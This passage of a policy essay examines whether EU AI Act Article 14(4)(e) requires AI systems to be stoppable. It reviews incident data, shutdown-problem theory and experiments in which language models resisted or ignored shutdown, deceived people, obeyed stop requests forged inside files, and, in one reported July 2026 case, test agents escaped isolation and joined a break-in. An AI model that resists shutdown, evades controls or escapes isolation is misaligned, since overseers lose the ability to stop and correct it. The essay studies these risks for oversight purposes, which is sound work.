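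The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faults and step in. This measures the right thing, but it requires specialists and a lot of money, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running experiments where the checklist leaves doubt.

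To be 95% confident that an overseer misses fewer than one fault in ten, a tester would have to stage 29 faults and see the overseer catch every one. If real faults occur only a few times a year, staging 29 in a single week would make the overseer far more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how well they normally catch faults. Spacing the faults realistically would take years.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators can observe procedures, such as the training a deployer gives, but can hardly verify the ability that Article 14 is about. While the Act was still a draft, the policy brief *Human oversight done right* proposed testing empirically whether human oversight prevents harm. The final Article 14 contains no such test.

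### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently review 1,400 incidents and record whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He resolved their disagreements himself or by rules he had registered in advance. He then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

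In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A stop was available in 340 of the 972 but nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
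| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **All** | **506** | **126** |

The technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 such cases that involved agentic systems, most of them vehicles or robots. A duty to build a stop function addresses this gap, but it helps much less where the means exist and nobody has the authority to use them. In the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, it was a built-in technical stop in only 32. Companies withdrew their own products in 76, and government orders stopped the system in another 58.

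The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, which is unlikely to include cases where a stop quietly prevented harm, so it is not a failure rate for AI in general. Some of the harms were also over before anyone could have reacted, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which counts as an incident with no stop. The coding adds uncertainty too. In about 80% of incidents, the two models initially agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

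The split between legal gaps (missing authority) and technical gaps (missing technology) is even less reliable. The coding rules automatically count harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting those cases as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. The result for physical harm depends much less on this rule. However, 18 of the 51 technical gaps for physical harm involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, where there was no machine to stop.

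## What if the AI system works against being stopped?

A CV-ranking tool does not resist being stopped, because it has no information about its stop button and no means of disabling it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. Most high-risk systems today are like this. An agentic system may be different, because it can read an email announcing its own shutdown and may have access to the computers that run its stop function.

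### Why would a system avoid a stop?

An AI system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal can have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because a shutdown usually leaves the goal unmet. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to fill forty vacancies by Friday. A halt on Wednesday would leave some open, so preventing the halt would serve the task the employer set.

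Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs more assumptions than it states. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying switched on when people want to stop it would help it fill vacancies but conflict with that other goal, and the argument doesn't show which goal weighs more. The argument therefore establishes an incentive to resist, but whether a given system acts on it depends on how its developer trained it.

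### Can a system learn without learning to avoid interruptions?

Training can teach an AI system to avoid being stopped. If staff halt a warehouse robot whenever it takes a shortcut through a corridor where people work, the robot earns less reward on that route, so it may learn to avoid the corridor or the staff. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a learner "safely interruptible" if it eventually learns, despite interruptions, the behaviour that would be best without them.

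Their definition, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates, has three parts: a signal that starts the interruption, a fixed behaviour that the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability that the signal takes effect. This probability has to rise towards 1, so that the agent eventually responds every time, but slowly enough that the agent can still learn from uninterrupted experience.

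Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, meets the definition if the agent explores enough. It estimates each action's value as if the best available action will follow, even when an interruption forces a different one, so the halts do not lower the corridor's estimated value. Sarsa, a closely related method, learns from the action that actually follows, including a forced one, so interruptions can distort what it learns unless the developer modifies the method. Groups of agents are harder to handle, because interrupting one may change what the whole group learns.

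These results concern what a system learns from being interrupted during training. They offer little reassurance about an agent built on a language model, which may already have learned from its training text that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

### When does a machine do better by deferring?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine in the paper tries to maximise a person's benefit but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the machine off.

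If a machine believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfectly informed person would allow the action if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

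The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Defers to a perfect overseer | Defers to one who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
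| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the machine does better by deferring only while the person's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. That rule is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the rule is awkward for Article 14, because human overseers can be distracted, badly trained or too trusting. A confident machine that had detected their mistakes would have a reason to bypass them.

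This approach therefore depends on keeping the machine uncertain about what the person wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if the person is imperfectly rational, the machine will remain under supervision only if it explicitly models that uncertainty. Standard neural networks give a single best estimate instead. A common training method makes the problem worse by requiring human raters to choose between two answers even when they can't compare them. Their choices then vary from one time to the next, so the raters look less rational than they are and the machine has less reason to defer to them.

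Giving the overseer better information does not reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine each have information the other lacks. In these cases, giving more information to the person or the machine can make the machine defer either more or less.

### Thornley's three theorems

In the off-switch game, the machine is trying to benefit the person. Thornley assumes only that the agent's preferences are consistent. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

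According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not mind shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally. Finally, the agent must care about tampering with the button only because of its effects.

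The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed. It keeps the two consistency assumptions and adds completeness, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long working life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the remaining pairs, at least 30, it prefers one life to the other, which gives it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

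According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent, one willing to give up a smaller gain now for a larger gain later, will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal to control the button. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and complete, and that they depend only on what it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would make it lose 101 facts at the next step. More patient agents would sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

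Thorstad's main criticism is that the First Theorem leaves out the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent can infer from a request to stop that somebody sees a danger, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. Thornley doubts that developers can rely on training agents to be averse to preventing shutdown. There are many ways to prevent a shutdown, and developers cannot tell whether an agent has learned to avoid all of them or only those that came up in training. They also cannot measure how strong the aversion is.

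Thorstad argues against the claim that AI may cause an existential catastrophe, so he can reasonably demand evidence that agents would resist being stopped even when the stakes are extreme. The stop-button rule covers much smaller harms. If an AI agent that handles benefits claims evaded one stop in a hundred, its provider would struggle to show that overseers could stop it, even though nobody's survival would be at risk.

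### Two designs that would leave the button alone

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The agent would choose at random between outcomes with different running times, however good or bad each was. He compares this to preferring mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but having no preference between either one and pistachio. Such an agent would pursue its goal as if it could not affect when it shuts down. Developers would train it by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same running time. Thornley and his co-authors found that this method worked well in simple learning agents.

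Thornley's training method reduces an agent's performance. Thorstad describes a small simulated game in which an agent collects coins and can extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends the game whenever that yields more coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method extends it only about half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. An employer might accept that loss for an agent that handles dismissals but not for one that schedules meetings.

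Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command absolute priority over the task. In ordinary decision theory, a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. If obeying a stop is worth 100 points to an agent and finishing the task is worth 101, it finishes the task. Under absolute priority, the agent ranks its options first by whether they obey the stop, and considers the task only to break ties. The priority has to depend on the instruction, since staying on is wrong only when the person has said to stop. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

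Taken literally, absolute priority would also mean that a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying a future stop outweighs any amount of useful work, so the safest agent would do nothing. A designer would need to set a level of risk low enough to ignore, so the priority would not be quite absolute.

### What have experiments found?

Experiments have found rates of shutdown resistance (behaviour that prevents, delays or evades a stop) ranging from 0% to more than 90%. The highest rates come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

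Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Thorstad also cites a check by Google DeepMind researchers in which more explicit instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Much of the original resistance therefore seems to come from models treating the instruction to finish the task as more important than the instruction to allow shutdown.

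Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. This matters for companies that deploy agents, because they would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and several sizes of Qwen3, in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful request. In scenarios that gave the model a motive to resist shutdown, it took a harmful action 15.8% of the time. The harmful actions included deceiving people and disclosing sensitive data, so this is not the share of models that blocked a shutdown. The rate was higher, at 26.0%, in scenarios where the temptation was to save effort.

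In the most recent large test, from October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, both released in the summer of 2026, failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in any of the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7% of tests in one set.

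| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | The model answered more problems after its shutdown should have taken effect | 88–95% for three models; 0–72% for the same models when told to comply |
| Chen and colleagues | The model took a harmful action when it had a motive to resist shutdown | 15.8% on average |
| Biyani and colleagues | The model postponed, refused or ignored a stop request | 0.8–3.6% on average, depending on the tasks |

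The rates differ mainly because the experiments measured different things. Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would accept a shutdown that interrupted their task when, at first, nobody had told them to allow it, while Biyani and colleagues gave an explicit order that the model could verify. The models differ too, so the lower recent rates do not prove that AI systems in general have become easier to stop.

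Removing the signature check raised Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. In most of these failures, the model kept working without openly refusing to stop. Some suspicion is useful, however, because an outsider can forge a stop request. When Biyani and colleagues hid false requests in files that the models read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A recruitment agent that obeyed every such message could be halted by an applicant who hid one in a CV.

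In the tests based on real developers' conversations, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' stated reason was to finish or submit their work first. The experiment tested only whether a model complied once a request arrived. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would have scored as fully compliant.

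### Does Article 14(4)(e) require corrigibility?

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out the problem in a 2015 paper, asked for much more than tolerance of an off switch. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible system also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

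Point (e) contains none of this, though recital 73 comes closer. Under the recital, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the ..." and responds to its human operator. But the recital is not binding, and the quoted wording concerns what the system can do, so a system that would override its constraints if it could, but cannot, still satisfies it.

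The best argument against reading corrigibility into the rule is that the rule requires the overseer to be able to bring the system to a safe halt, which the provider may achieve with controls outside the model. If an employer can revoke an agent's passwords and shut down its server, the agent stops whether or not the model is disposed to comply. Such controls also avoid the problem of forged requests, because they don't depend on the model recognizing an order as genuine. Providers can also test these controls, whereas nobody can yet reliably measure a model's disposition.

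This argument holds only while the system cannot access the controls. An agent that manages a company's servers may have permission to change the server that runs its own stop function. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not trying to avoid a shutdown, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, but they did get past barriers that OpenAI had relied on. Hugging Face's own defences, which the agents did not control, stopped the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from.

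External controls also depend on somebody deciding to use them. An agent that hid its mistakes from the overseer could avoid being stopped without disabling any switch. Point (e) therefore depends on point (a), because an overseer whom the system misleads cannot monitor it properly and will not know when to intervene.

Article 14(4)(e) is therefore better read as not requiring corrigibility, though a provider may need evidence of it when the system could prevent people from stopping it. The provider of a CV-ranking tool needs no such evidence. For an agent with wide access to a company's computers, the provider has to either put the stop function out of the agent's reach or show that the agent will not interfere with it. The first is much easier to prove. A provider that relies only on a typed "stop" message has the weakest case, since even the best models in the October tests sometimes kept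 running after receiving such a message.

The text could make this clearer. Perez notes that stop rules, including this one, rarely specify how to handle resistance or evasion. Thornley has called Article 14 a good provision while agreeing that it could be more specific. The researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set AI safety priorities went a little further. They listed interruptibility as a principle for managing agents, separate from human oversight.

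EU policy on general-purpose models addresses the danger more directly. Under the voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, makers of the most capable models should assess systemic risks such as loss of control, which includes people losing the ability to shut a model down. The Code applies only to the company that makes the model. A provider building a recruitment agent on another company's model would need to know how that model behaves when someone tries to stop it, and can use the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires to request the assessment results.
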